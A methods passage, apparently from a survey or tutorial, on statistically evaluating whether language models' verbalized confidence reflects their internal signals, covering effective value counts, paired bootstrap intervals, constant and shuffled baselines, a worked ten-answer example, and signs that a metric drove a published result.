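A histogram of each signal's scores shows most of the problems in this section. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values, and that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. The number of distinct values can mislead because it counts a value used once the same as one used a thousand times. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the exponential of the entropy as an effective number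 of values. If a model states 95 for 90 answers and ten other values once each, it uses eleven distinct values, but the effective number is 1.7.

It helps to report results for each task separately, because pooling tasks can make differences in their difficulty look like agreement. The number of wrong answers in each task also matters. In one test in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 made only six errors, too few to assess whether the answers it withdrew tended to be wrong.

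A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between two signals' scores. Each round draws answers at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, scores both signals on that sample, and records the difference. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Using the same sample for both signals removes the variation they share, such as the effect of an unusually hard draw of questions.

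Resampling has to keep related answers together. Sarfati and colleagues had several forecasts for each question, so they resampled whole questions, and *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* resampled whole students. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual normal-approximation intervals with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, a model that gets 20 out of 20 right would have an interval of zero width.

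A study should report two baseline scores computed on its own data, one for the best constant and one for the model's own numbers after shuffling. For comparisons with correctness, the simplest constant is the overall accuracy.

**Undefined cases.** The study should count them and state the rule it used, such as scoring constant stated confidence as zero.

Kim and Kang's checklist covers the prompt and how the internal signal is read. Repeating the main result with a second response format is a useful addition. Ghosh and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.13 between confidence given as a number from 0 to 100 and confidence given as one of five phrases. The models stated 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but when a wrong answer lost two points and a right one earned one, they declined to answer 26.8% of those same questions.

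### A worked case

Suppose a study claims that speaker D reports its internal confidence in individual answers. This example uses ten answers, which is far too few for a real study but enough to show the steps.

The claim is about an internal signal, so AUROC and ECE don't test it. D uses only two values, the higher for six of its ten answers and the lower for the other four. Its Spearman correlation with the internal signal is 0.85, the highest possible with this split. Only one of the 210 ways to assign the four low values gives a correlation this high, so a shuffle test gives p = 0.005.

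| Measure | D | Best constant | D's numbers shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFG | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| cMFG | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

With the constant fixed at 0.91, the bootstrap interval for D's advantage on MFG is about 0.01 to 0.07, so D seems so far to put its lower number on the appropriate answers. On cMFG, which counts every confidence level equally, D has no advantage over a constant.

The study then separates the tasks. Suppose again that answers 1 to 4 come from a hard task and the rest from an easy one. D stated 0.80 for every answer on the hard task and 0.95 for every answer on the easy one, so both within-task correlations are undefined, and the rule above scores them as zero. The claim about single answers therefore fails, despite the pooled correlation of 0.85 and its small p-value. The study can still report the difference between the two tasks and the lack of variation within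 each.

### Signs that the metric decided the result

Several patterns in a published paper should make a reader check whether another metric would reverse the conclusion:

- The paper draws conclusions about single answers from a correlation between averages.
- Calibration improves because accuracy moved. In *Not One Belief*, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38 after persuasion, but average confidence stayed about 0.3 below accuracy both times.
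- ECE is almost equal to accuracy, which happens when every confidence score is close to zero. An early output file for *Not One Belief* divided scores by 100 twice and gave ECEs of 0.582 and 0.435, when accuracy was 0.59 and 0.44.
- The agreement appears only after recalibration. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, raw stated confidence and the probe's score had a pooled correlation of 0.086. After recalibration within each pairing of model and question set, it was 0.83, mostly because both scores then reflected how hard each set was.
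- The result depends on a cutoff that one score rarely crosses. Ghosh and colleagues counted 86 answers with low stated confidence and high sampling agreement, and only nine with the reverse, using a cutoff of 0.5 for both. Recalibrated stated confidence almost never exceeded 0.5. The average difference between the two scores was −0.006, so the models were not understating their confidence overall.
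- A value-based score is high, but the paper has no histogram and no constant baseline.
- The number of tasks behind an average differs between models, which suggests that undefined cases dropped out.
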